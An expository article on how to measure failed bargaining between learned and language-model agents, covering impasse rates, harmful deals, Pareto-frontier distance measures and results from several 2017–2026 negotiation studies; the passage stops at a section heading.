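# How to measure the cost of failed bargaining between learned agents

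## What counts as a failure in bargaining?

In bargaining, two or more parties try to settle on one of several arrangements that would benefit them all. A buyer and a seller haggle over a price, a union and an employer over wages, two states over a border. People now use software for some of this bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in a one-week marketplace for the company's employees. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) names Walmart among the firms that already use language models to negotiate with suppliers.

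A learned agent is a program whose bargaining behaviour comes from training, not from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers test learned agents by letting them bargain many times and scoring the results. The scores often conflict, partly because bargaining can go wrong in different ways.

### The bargaining problem

The standard definition comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit "in more than one way". It describes their situation with a set of points and one special point. Each point in the set is a pair of payoffs (u1, u2), where a payoff is a number that measures how much a party values an outcome. The set is bounded. It is also convex, because parties who can agree on X or on Y can also agree to toss a weighted coin between the two, which makes every point on the line from X to Y available.

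The fallback is what each party gets if there is no deal and nobody does any further harm. Nash set it at zero for both parties. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo, and other writers call it the disagreement point or the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement).

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash gave every item a value for each of them. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill swaps his book for the pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. Both would do better with a larger swap, in which Bill gives the book, whip, ball and bat and gets the pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill keeps the ball in this larger swap, he gains 14, but Jack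 gains only 4.

The two larger swaps lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain unless another loses. The swap of book for pen falls short of the frontier.

The surplus is the most that the parties could jointly gain over their fallbacks by agreeing. Adding their gains makes sense only in a common unit. Nash's payoffs have no natural scale (doubling all of Bill's numbers would still describe the same preferences), so 12 + 5 means little by itself. Money provides a common unit when each party values it roughly in proportion to the amount. If a seller would take no less than 40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 50, the surplus is 10, any price from 40 to 50 divides it, and the frontier is the straight line u1 + u2 = 10.

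Much of the research on cooperation between learned agents has studied social dilemmas rather than bargaining. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the classic social dilemma, there is one obvious cooperative outcome, but each player earns more by defecting. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) contrasts this with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, both get nothing. Neither player gains from a mismatch, so neither is tempted to defect. But the first player prefers B and the second prefers S, and they can easily end up with nothing if each holds out, for instance because their designers had different ideas of what is fair.

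### How learned agents come to bargain

Some agents learn to bargain through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. The reward is the payoff from the bargain. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues put two such agents on a grid, where each claims cells by stepping on them. At the end, each agent's reward is its share of the cells. If one steps on a cell the other has already claimed, the bargaining breaks down and both receive −1. The agents have to learn from these rewards alone how much they can take.

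Language models already have general training, and the tester assigns them a role. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, act as buyers or sellers. Each model had a private reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. The prompt also included a payoff formula, under which a buyer with reservation price b who pays price p earns b − p, a seller with reservation price s earns p − s, and no deal earns 0. Each negotiation could last up to ten rounds. The researchers then trained two smaller models further in the same setting, first on example negotiations and then by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent.

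A test of this sort records the offers, the messages, any acceptance or exit, and the round in which the negotiation ended. Offers can be hard to identify in free conversation, where a price may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, so Bergemann and colleagues made the models submit offers and acceptances through separate commands. Liang and Xu used another language model to extract the final terms from the conversation. They then had a model from a different company check 300 negotiations, and the two readings matched every time on whether there was a deal.

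The tester computes each side's payoff from the terms and the private values. Because the tester knows both sides' values, which the negotiators usually do not, it can also compute the payoffs they could have reached.

### Five ways to fail

With the fallback and the frontier as reference points, there are five ways for talks to fail.

1. The parties reach no deal although a worthwhile one existed. An impasse is any ending without a deal, and it counts as a failure only if there was something to gain. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating language agents, sets the bar at outcomes strictly better than every party's fallback, on the ground that a party who is merely indifferent may sensibly walk away to avoid the effort or the risk. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 330 of 1,080 talks between language-model drivers ended without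 agreement. But an impasse can also be the right answer. For 200 of the 600 items in their tournament, Bergemann and colleagues set the buyer's limit below the seller's, so that no price could suit both.

2. The parties agree on a deal that both could improve. Bill and Jack do this if they stop at the book for the pen. The record shows a success, and only someone who knows both parties' values can see the loss.

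3. The parties reach a deal too late. Testers usually put a price on delay with a discount factor: at a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 if the deal comes in the second round and 8.1 in the third. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 talks between language models over supply contracts. The theory they used as a benchmark has rational parties agreeing after 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. The models captured 95.4% of the best possible joint profit if delay costs nothing, and 66.2% after discounting. The second figure depends heavily on the discount factors in the prompt, and the authors themselves treat it as a stress test, since a round between language models takes seconds.

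4. One party accepts a deal worse than its fallback. Liang and Xu instructed every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of talks, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest tier never. The other party may do very well out of such a deal, and a plain count of agreements treats it as a success.

5. The talks end in a conflict outcome, one that leaves the parties worse off than their fallbacks, for instance because somebody carried out a threat. Nash's 1950 model has no room for this, because he assumed that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations with threats.

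Whether a failure counts as an impasse or a conflict depends on which outcome the tester treats as the fallback. Schmid and colleagues treat their −1 as the status quo point, so a breakdown in their grid world is an impasse. If the agents would have had 0 by never meeting, the same −1 is a small conflict. The essay *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a game in which two nations divide a territory worth 100 and, if they cannot agree, fight a war that costs each of them 50 in expectation. The war follows automatically from disagreement, and calling it the "disagreement point" understates how bad it is. It is safer to ask what each party would have if the talks stopped and nobody did anything more.

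### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that the lack of an acceptable deal is rarely a good explanation for a fight. In its example, two states can divide $100 between them or go to war over it. War costs each state $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

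Let x be state A's share in a settlement, p be A's chance of winning a war, and cA and cB be the two sides' costs of fighting. If each state cares only about its average payoff, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers any settlement with x above p − cA, and B prefers any settlement with x below p + cB. The gap between these limits is cA + cB, so whenever fighting is costly, there are deals that both sides prefer to war, and the range of such deals grows with the total cost.

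Fearon has to assume that there is some true probability of victory, that the parties do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the thing in dispute finely enough. He considers the last assumption the most doubtful, but notes that side payments, links to other issues or a lottery can usually make up for an object that is hard to divide. To explain why the parties still miss deals that exist, he points to private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and to commitment problems, where a party would later have an incentive to break the agreement.

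His explanations concern rational states, and learned agents may fight for cruder reasons, such as bad training. But the existence of a better deal follows from the payoffs, however well or badly anyone reasons. So a tester who finds two agents in a costly fight can usually name settlements that both should have preferred.

### Four pairs of negotiators

An invented example lets us compare scores on the same data. Four pairs of negotiators, A to D, each hold 100 talks. Every talk has a surplus of 10, as with the bicycle. Each party's fallback is 0, and the frontier is u1 + u2 = 10.

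| Pair | What happens in 100 talks | Average payoff to party 1 | Average payoff to party 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 deals at (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| B | 80 deals at (5, 5), 20 impasses at (0, 0) | (80 × 5 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 4 | 4 |
| C | 99 deals at (5, 5), 1 conflict outcome at (−95, −95) | (99 × 5 − 95) / 100 = 4 | 4 |
| D | 100 deals at (9, 1) | 9 | 1 |

Pair A always agrees, and always on a deal that both could improve, since (5, 5) was there to be had. Pair B finds an excellent deal four times in five and otherwise leaves with nothing. Pair C is nearly perfect and once ends in disaster. Pair D commits none of the five failures: every deal is on the frontier and beats both fallbacks, and the only possible complaint is about the division. (No pair makes late or loss-making deals.)

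Pairs A, B and C all average exactly (4, 4), so no score computed from average payoffs can tell them apart. Whether we add the two averages, multiply them or take the smaller one, the score is the same for all three pairs. The sum, for example, is 8 for A, B and C, and 10 for D. Holding more talks would not help as long as the outcomes keep the same frequencies.

One can reasonably argue that this does not matter, because in the utility theory Nash used, a gamble is worth exactly the average of its possible payoffs. If the numbers in the table are utilities in his sense, a party should not care whether A, B or C represents it in its next talk.

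But the payoffs in tests are mostly money, points or shares, and Nash accepted money as a stand-in for utility only over a range where its value to the person is roughly proportional to the amount. That is plausible between 0 and 10 but much less so down to −95, where a loss of 95 may hurt far more than nineteen times as much as a gain of 5 helps. And even if the client is indifferent between the pairs, a developer who wants to repair the agents has to know which pair they are dealing with. Pair A has to learn to look for better deals, while pair B already finds them but fails to close them. In pair C, 99 of the 100 talks need no repair.

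## What does the share of failed talks tell us?

The simplest score for bargaining is the deal rate, the share of talks that end in agreement. The impasse rate is the share that end without a deal. The two rates add up to 100% if the tester counts every ending other than an agreement as an impasse.

Both rates are easy to compute, because the tester needs to know only how each talk ended, not the payoffs. Researchers who study human negotiation have often ignored these rates. Many dropped the talks that ended without a deal, or gave them a substitute score, and then compared the deals that remained. Tripp and Sondak (1992), in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*, examined the impasse rate as an outcome measure alongside Pareto efficiency.

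The four invented pairs score as follows:

| Pair | Talks without a deal | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| B | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| C | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| D | 0 of 100 | 0% |

The impasse rate distinguishes pair B from the others, which average payoffs could not do. But pair C gets a nearly perfect score, because the rate counts its one disaster the same as talks that end politely without a deal. Pairs A and D tie for first place, although pair A never finds the best deal and pair D splits it nine to one. Real agents can behave like pair A. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), language models agreed in 96.2% of 160 talks, but only 0.7% of their deals lay on the Pareto frontier.

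### Failures that are not bargaining failures

Mistakes in recording how talks end can distort the impasse rate. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), agents divided goods in free conversation while a simple program searched the text for an acceptance. The program found agreement in 27 of 30 talks, or 90%. The researchers then read the three failures. In one, the agents had settled on 60 units of one good and 40 of the other but never wrote the word "ACCEPT". In another, they had written it on the wrong line. Only the third involved real confusion, so the true deal rate was about 97%, and the measured impasse rate of 10% was three times the true rate.

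Separate commands for offers and acceptances avoid this problem but can cause another. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a model that tried to accept an offer but included an amount, which the rules did not allow. It repeated the mistake until it ran out of retries and forfeited the talk. A limit on the number of turns can also end talks that might have succeeded. In one condition of *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), 106 of 119 talks between one pair of models reached the limit.

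Whether such endings belong in the impasse rate depends on who is using it. A client who wanted the deal has lost it either way, but a developer would fix a formatting error differently from an agent that concedes too little. It seems best to count these endings in the total and also report them separately.

### Sorting talks by whether a deal was worth making

Every impasse in the invented talks was a loss because a surplus of 10 was always available, but most tests include some talks with no surplus. If the bicycle seller from the first section still wants at least 40 but the buyer will pay no more than 35, any price leaves at least one of them worse off than no deal, so they should walk away.

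So the tester has to sort the talks by whether a worthwhile deal existed, as well as by how they ended:

| | The parties agree | The parties do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| **A worthwhile deal existed** | Correct deal | Missed deal |
| **No worthwhile deal existed** | Harmful deal | Correct walk-away |

A high deal rate is good in the top row, but every deal in the bottom row is a mistake, so a single rate over both rows mixes successes with mistakes. If a third of the talks have no worthwhile deal, a flawless pair has a deal rate of 67%, while a pair that agrees to anything has a rate of 100%.

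The mixture also makes it hard to compare tests. Suppose a pair closes 90% of worthwhile deals and always walks away from the rest. Its raw deal rate is 90% in a test where every deal is worthwhile and 45% in a test where half of them are.

Agreements in the top left cell also need to be checked against each party's limit, because the parties can miss a worthwhile deal and agree on a bad one, as when a buyer with a limit of 50 pays 55 for the bicycle. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* counts these cases separately. Of the 360 talks in one of its conditions, 80 ended correctly, 274 were missed deals, three were agreements where no deal could suit both sides, and three were agreements beyond a party's limit.

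This sorting depends on knowing both sides' limits. In a real market often nobody knows both, so a 20% impasse rate may mean that the agents missed a possible deal in a fifth of their talks, or that they were right to walk away each time.

### Fifteen thousand talks, sorted

The tournament by Bergemann and colleagues shows how much the sorting matters. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, all of which now have successors. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 items, 400 with gains from trade and 200 without, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

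The table gives each model's averages over its five opponents. The surplus share is the fraction of the surplus a side gets when the parties reach a deal within both limits. If the seller's limit is 40, the buyer's is 50 and the price is 47, the seller's share is 70%. The last column covers only the items without gains from trade.

| Model | Deal rate as buyer / seller | Surplus share as buyer / seller | Losing deals accepted as seller |
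|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% / 95.6% | 47.2% / 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% / 91.7% | 44.9% / 72.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% / 95.2% | 34.1% / 57.7% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% / 92.1% | 35.1% / 49.6% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% / 94.9% | 24.3% / 57.6% | 1.9% |

o3 bargains hard without losing more deals than the other models, and it has both the highest surplus shares and the highest deal rates. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it still closed the fewest deals and kept the least from them.

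The published rates also let us fill in the two-by-two table for the whole tournament:

| | The parties agree | The parties do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000 talks with gains from trade** | 9,390, of which 40 hurt one side | 610 |
| **5,000 talks without** | about 60 | about 4,940 |

About 37% of the talks ended in impasse, but in roughly nine in ten of those, the models were right to walk away. They missed 6.1% of the worthwhile deals.

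Sellers accepted a losing price in 55 of the 5,000 talks without gains from trade, and o3 was the buyer in 50 of those 55. That is 5.0% of the talks without gains from trade in which o3 was the buyer. In these talks with o3, GPT-4.1 accepted a losing price 11.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.5% and DeepSeek-V3 0.5%. When o3 sold to itself, it never accepted one.

GPT-4.1 made 23 losing sales in its 1,000 talks of this kind, all to o3, one of five buyers that also included a copy of GPT-4.1. A tester who had left o3 out of the tournament would have found no losing sales by GPT-4.1. The deal rate alone doesn't reveal these losses either, since GPT-4.1 has the second-best deal rate of the five sellers.

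Bergemann and colleagues think that the weaker sellers conceded under pressure from o3. The counts fit that explanation but don't show which of o3's tactics worked. Each pairing had 200 talks, so a rate of 0.5% is a single talk, and the small differences in the table mean little.

### How training can raise one score and lower another

The two smaller models that Bergemann and colleagues trained were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The negotiations they learned to imitate came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself, and their fixed opponent in reinforcement learning was GPT-4.1. The results for the larger model as a seller, again against GPT-4.1, are the most striking:

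| Stage | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Deal rate × surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 58.0% | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |

After imitation training, the model held out for better terms and missed half of the worthwhile deals. Reinforcement learning then taught it to close deals, but it lost the better terms. The last column multiplies the two scores, as Bergemann and colleagues do when they rank the models in the tournament. The product approximates the seller's share of the surplus over all worthwhile talks, counting impasses as zero. By that measure, the imitation stage made this seller worse, although its share of the surplus in completed deals rose by almost 19 percentage points. The share in completed deals leaves out the surplus lost when worthwhile talks fail.

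The larger model as a buyer and the smaller model as a seller also closed fewer deals after imitation, but in both cases better terms more than made up for the lost deals. But imitation raised the smaller model's deal rate as a buyer against GPT-4.1 from 70.0% to 86.3%, perhaps because the model had been such a weak negotiator that any coherent example helped.

The researchers trace the seesaw to the reward. A trainee could earn up to 2.5 points per negotiation. Up to 1.5 points were for well-formed commands and for consistency, such as not accepting an offer worse than one it had already rejected. The remaining point was for the trainee's share of the surplus, and it earned zero for this part if there was no deal or if the deal was beyond its own limit.

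Suppose a seller has a limit of 50 and the buyer will pay at most 40. The seller should walk away, but it gets no outcome reward for doing so. If it sells at 38, it loses 12 and also gets no outcome reward. As long as its offers have been consistent, its total reward is the same either way. Since an acceptable deal always brings an outcome reward and walking away never does, training pushes the model towards agreement, and no penalty discourages it from going past its limit.

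The share of harmful deals changed accordingly. On items without gains from trade, the smaller model as a seller accepted losing deals from GPT-4.1 in 4.0% of talks before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it also accepted losing deals in 6.5% of talks with o3-mini, which it had never met in training. The larger model stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, so the flawed reward does not have this effect on every model. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the limit, which would at least make a losing deal score differently from no deal.

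### Who caused the failure?

A missed deal is a failure of the pair, and we cannot tell from the rate which side was to blame, though we sometimes can from the transcripts. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) examined the histories of talks between buyer and seller agents and found that most deadlocks came from the agents' behaviour. For example, buyers often kept demanding a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum.

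*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) shows why it can be wrong to blame a failed deal on whoever voted against it. In each game, three groups each had a representative. The same language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, filled all three roles, with instructions to earn as much as possible for whichever group it was representing. One of the three publicly asked for a plan. Another, the proposer, chose the only offer, and then all three cast binding votes. A single no vote gave every group its fallback.

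The payoffs in one game were these:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The requesting representative voted no because its group would have lost nine points under the offer, so everyone got the fallback. Each of the 60 games had two plans that helped everyone and one that gave the proposer the most points but left the requesting group worse off.

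Ali gave each game to two copies of the proposer. Only one copy saw how many groups would gain under each plan. Everything else was the same, and both copies were reminded that the offer needed three yes votes. The groups agreed on a mutual gain in 6 of 60 games without the counts and 31 of 60 with them, a difference of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). In an earlier set of 60 games, the number rose from 1 to 37, but only the proposer with the counts had received the reminder, so the effect of the counts could not be separated from the effect of the reminder.

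The counts improved the model's proposals only to about the level of chance. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them half the time. Without the counts, the model did far worse because it kept proposing the plan that was best for itself. We also don't know whether the counts led it to consider the votes, since it may have just picked a plan marked with a three.

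Every vote was correct. Of the 120 offers that proposers made across both conditions, all 37 that helped everyone passed. The other 83 would have harmed the requesting group, and its representative vetoed every one. In all 60 games, that representative had asked for a plan that would benefit everyone.

The impasse rate in these games is 83 out of 120, or 69%. All 83 impasses count as missed deals, because a worthwhile deal existed in every game. The requesting party was right to reject each offer it vetoed in these games, and only the proposer could have put a better plan to the vote. Counting vetoes would still attribute all 83 impasses to the requesting party.

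So a veto count shows who ended the talks, not who caused them to fail. To judge the cause, the tester must know whether the offer was worse than the voter's fallback, which other offers the proposer could have made, and what the others had asked for. Even then, a bad offer does not prove bad faith. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) measures how often a party's proposals fail by the smallest possible number of rejections. A high rate might mean that the party designs its offers to fall just short, but the paper warns that a real conflict of interests or mistaken beliefs about the others can produce the same pattern.

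Changing the voting rule is an easy way to lower the impasse rate, but Ali also shows that it can have drawbacks. In a separate study, GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight plans, and exactly one of them helped everyone. Each game ran under two message conditions, giving 24 votes per rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, compared with two under unanimity.

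Majority rule produced a deal in 63% of cases, compared with 8% under unanimity. But all 15 majority deals left one group below its fallback, while both unanimous deals helped everyone. Even under unanimity, proposers put the one good compromise to a vote in only two of the 24 cases, so talks that would have ended in a harmful deal ended in no deal instead. That is better for the group that would have lost, but whether it is better overall depends on how much the others would have gained.

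### What to report besides the deal rate

When two language models bargain, each one's results depend on the other, as GPT-4.1's record with o3 illustrates. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore replace one side with a program. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the program has a private limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and follows fixed rules for accepting, countering and walking away. A language model puts the program's moves into words but cannot change them. Every tested agent faces the same 1,800 talks, so differences in results come from the agents.

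TERMS-Bench has six main measures:

- the deal rate in talks where a worthwhile deal exists;
- the agent's average surplus share when it reaches a deal in those talks;
- its average surplus share over all of those talks, with impasses as zero, which equals the deal rate times the share in deals;
- the false agreement rate, which is the deal rate in talks where no worthwhile deal exists;
- the error in the agent's stated beliefs about the program's limit, urgency and stance;
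- the share of talks with a serious rule violation, such as a price beyond the agent's own limit.

The researchers tested 13 language models, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also tested simple rules that concede a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. A few of the results:

| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Surplus share over all worthwhile talks |
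|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Fixed rule, concedes 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Every language model except GPT-4o-mini, which is older and smaller, closed at least 95% of the worthwhile deals, so the deal rate hardly distinguishes the others. Doubao and the fixed rule both closed 99.9%, more than Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus earned a third more than Doubao and almost twice as much as the rule. The deal rate can still identify a negotiator as poor as GPT-4o-mini, but a few lines of code are enough to score well on it.

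To find out why an agent falls short, Zhang and colleagues also ran talks in which they told the agent the program's private limit, urgency and stance. GPT-4o-mini could not make use of this information, and 98% of its gap to the best possible play remained. Having to guess what the other side wanted was therefore not its main problem.

In the 600 talks without a worthwhile deal, the false agreement rate was zero for every model except Qwen3.6-Plus, where it was 0.17%, or one talk. This rate can also make an agent look better than it is, because an agent that would have kept haggling until the program walked out or time ran out scores the same as one that recognised no deal was possible and left. Zhang and colleagues separately record how often the agent itself ends the talk, and the models differ widely on this measure.

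The program in TERMS-Bench never offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, so a false agreement can only hurt the agent under test. An agent that talks weaker partners into loss-making deals, as o3 did with GPT-4.1, would therefore show no harmful deals on this benchmark. To detect this behavior, the tester has to use partners that can make mistakes and count the harmful deals on both sides.

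## How far did a deal fall short of the best available deals?

Two parties can agree on a deal that leaves both with less than they could have had. To measure the loss, the tester compares their deal with the Pareto frontier, which requires knowing what each party would have got from every other possible deal. When there are few possible deals, such as the 24 ways to divide a book, two hats and three balls between two people, a program can list them all. It then removes each deal for which there is an alternative that is better for one party and no worse for the other. The remaining deals form the frontier. When terms such as a price can take any value, the program has to search for frontier points or work from a sample of deals.

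### Three ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure is the share of deals that lie on the frontier. Pair A scores 0%, because its deals at (4, 4) are worse for both parties than (5, 5). It would also score 0% if it always agreed on (4.9, 4.9), so the share measures how often a pair misses the frontier but not by how much.

The second measure is the straight-line distance from the deal to the nearest point on the frontier. For pair A, the nearest point is (5, 5), so the distance is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41.

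The third measure is based on how far both gains could grow by the same factor. Let t be the largest number for which some available outcome gives each party at least t times its gain from the deal. The proportional efficiency is 1/t, and the proportional shortfall is 1 − 1/t. Pair A got (4, 4) but could have got (5, 5), so t is 1.25, the efficiency is 0.8 and the shortfall is 0.2.

| Pair | Deals on the frontier | Average distance, deals only | Proportional efficiency, deals only | Average distance, all talks |
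|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 100 | 1.41 | 0.8 | 1.41 |
| B | 80 of 80 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| C | 99 of 99 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| D | 100 of 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Over completed deals alone, all three measures distinguish pair A from the others, which the impasse rate could not do, but pairs B, C and D all get perfect scores. Including the failed talks doesn't help much. An impasse at (0, 0) is 7.07 from the frontier and pair C's disaster is 141 from it, but A, B and C tie again when we average the distance over 100 talks. They tie because the frontier is a straight line here, so the distance is the missing joint payoff divided by √2 and averages exactly as the payoffs do. It seems better to compute the distance over deals only and report the failed talks alongside it.

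### What happens when the units change

Suppose the payoffs are in dollars, and the tester switches to recording party 2's payoffs in dimes. Party 2's numbers become ten times as large, but nothing about the bargain has changed. Pair A's deal becomes (4, 40), and the frontier becomes the line 10u1 + u2 = 100. The distance from the deal to that line is (100 − 40 − 40) / √(10² + 1²) = 1.99, up from 1.41.

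The nearest point on the frontier has also moved, from (5, 5) to about (5.98, 40.2), which is $5.98 for party 1 and $4.02 for party 2. A dime for party 2 now covers the same distance on the graph as a dollar for party 1, so the shortest path to the frontier gives nearly all of the improvement to party 1.

The proportional efficiency stays at 0.8, because (5, 50) is still 1.25 times (4, 40). A change of units multiplies the deal and all its alternatives by the same number, which cancels out in the ratio.

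This matters most when the parties' payoffs have no common unit, as in Nash's barter. Bill and Jack gained 8 and 3 by swapping the book for the pen. If they could have tossed a weighted coin to choose between the two larger swaps, they could have gained about 12.6 and 4.7 on average, 1.57 times as much for each. So their efficiency was 1/1.57, or about 0.64, and rescaling Bill's payoffs or Jack's wouldn't change it.

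Testers who prefer distances can put each party on a scale from 0 at its fallback to 1 at its ideal deal. Pair A's deal is then (0.4, 0.4), and its distance is 0.14 whether payoffs are counted in dollars or dimes. But the scale depends on the ideal deals, so adding an option that no pair would agree to can change the distances. If the new option is better for party 2 than its current ideal but terrible for party 1, party 2's scale stretches and the distances shrink.

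The proportional measure has a different weakness, because it depends on the fallback. If the tester wrongly put both of pair A's fallbacks at −10, they would seem to have gained 14 each out of a possible 15, and their efficiency would rise from 0.8 to 0.93. The measure also makes no sense for a party that lost from the deal, because scaling up a loss makes it worse, so the tester has to set loss-making deals aside and count them separately.

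### One price or several terms

None of the three measures is useful when the parties bargain only over price. Every price between the bicycle seller's 40 and the buyer's 50 is on the frontier, because one party can gain only what the other loses. Prices of 45 and 49 both get a perfect score, although 49 divides the surplus nine to one, as in pair D. Price was also the only term in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, so all 9,350 deals within both parties' limits were on the frontier, leaving aside any cost of delay.

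A price of 55 is technically on the frontier even though the buyer loses 5, because lowering the price or calling off the sale would leave the seller worse off.

Pair A must therefore have bargained over something besides the price. Say the seller offers to deliver the bicycle. Delivery costs the seller 3 and is worth only 1 to the buyer. Each party gains 4 with delivery at a price of 47, but would gain 5 without delivery at a price of 45. A deal can fall short here because the parties value delivery differently.

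In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) ran both kinds of talks with copies of GPT-4 Turbo told to act out different personalities. In 1,000 talks, the agents split $100. In another 500, they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One agent valued an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3, and the other valued them in the opposite order.

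If these two agents split everything equally, each gets $30. If they share the bananas but one takes the crepes and the other takes the apples, each gets $40, so the equal split has a proportional efficiency of 0.75. The joint value ranges from $40 to $80 depending on who gets what, while in the other game it is $100 after every deal.

The agents agreed in 64.3% of the talks over money and 89.0% of the talks over goods. Noh and Chang think agreement was easier over goods because the agents' opposite valuations made better deals possible. That is plausible, but that game also had more goods to trade, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Noh and Chang suggest repeating it with agents who value the goods alike.

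### Early counts of efficient deals

Researchers have counted the deals on the frontier since at least *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). That paper trained small neural networks on 5,808 conversations between pairs of people dividing books, hats and balls. All the items together were worth 10 points to each side, but neither side could see how the other valued each item, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

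The first agent only imitated the human negotiators. The other three versions added reinforcement learning, planning or both to make the agent pursue points. When planning, the agent generated ten possible messages, simulated how the conversation would continue after each, and sent the most promising one. All four versions negotiated with people. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

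| Agent | Talks with a deal | Deals on the frontier | Talks that ended on the frontier | Joint points per talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 66.2% | 51% | 10.5 |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 69.1% | 47% | 9.3 |
| With planning | 72.1% | 78.3% | 56% | 10.6 |
| With both | 57.2% | 82.4% | 47% | 8.8 |

The agent with both improvements had the highest share of deals on the frontier, above the 76.9% for the human pairs in the training data. But it failed to agree in more than four talks out of ten, and it and its partners earned the fewest joint points. The human pairs agreed in 80.1% of their talks, so 62% of all their talks ended on the frontier, a higher share than for any of the agents.

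A tough negotiator can raise its frontier share in two ways without benefiting anyone else. First, talks that would have ended in a mediocre deal may end in no deal, which removes them from the count. Second, a deal that gives the agent everything it values is on the frontier, however little the other side gets. The published averages don't show how much of the 82.4% comes from each effect.

Sunder, Vig and colleagues used a stricter count in *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018). Their reinforcement learners negotiated over which of six clauses to include in a contract, and a clause could be worth from −12 to 12 points to a party. The researchers called a deal optimal only if it was on the frontier and both parties scored above zero, which excludes deals like the bicycle at 55. They reported the optimal deals as a share of all talks and as a share of deals. Agents that moved at random agreed every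 time, but only 24.6% of their deals were optimal.

Some of the trained agents were selfish, with a reward equal to their own score. Others were prosocial, and earned that reward only if the deal was optimal. A selfish agent with a prosocial partner reached an optimal deal in 86.7% of talks, compared with 82.3% for two prosocial agents. But the two prosocial agents had a slightly higher average joint score, 1.31 against 1.28, out of a best possible 1.40. One possible reason is that some optimal deals are worth more in total than others.

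### Contracts with uncertain costs

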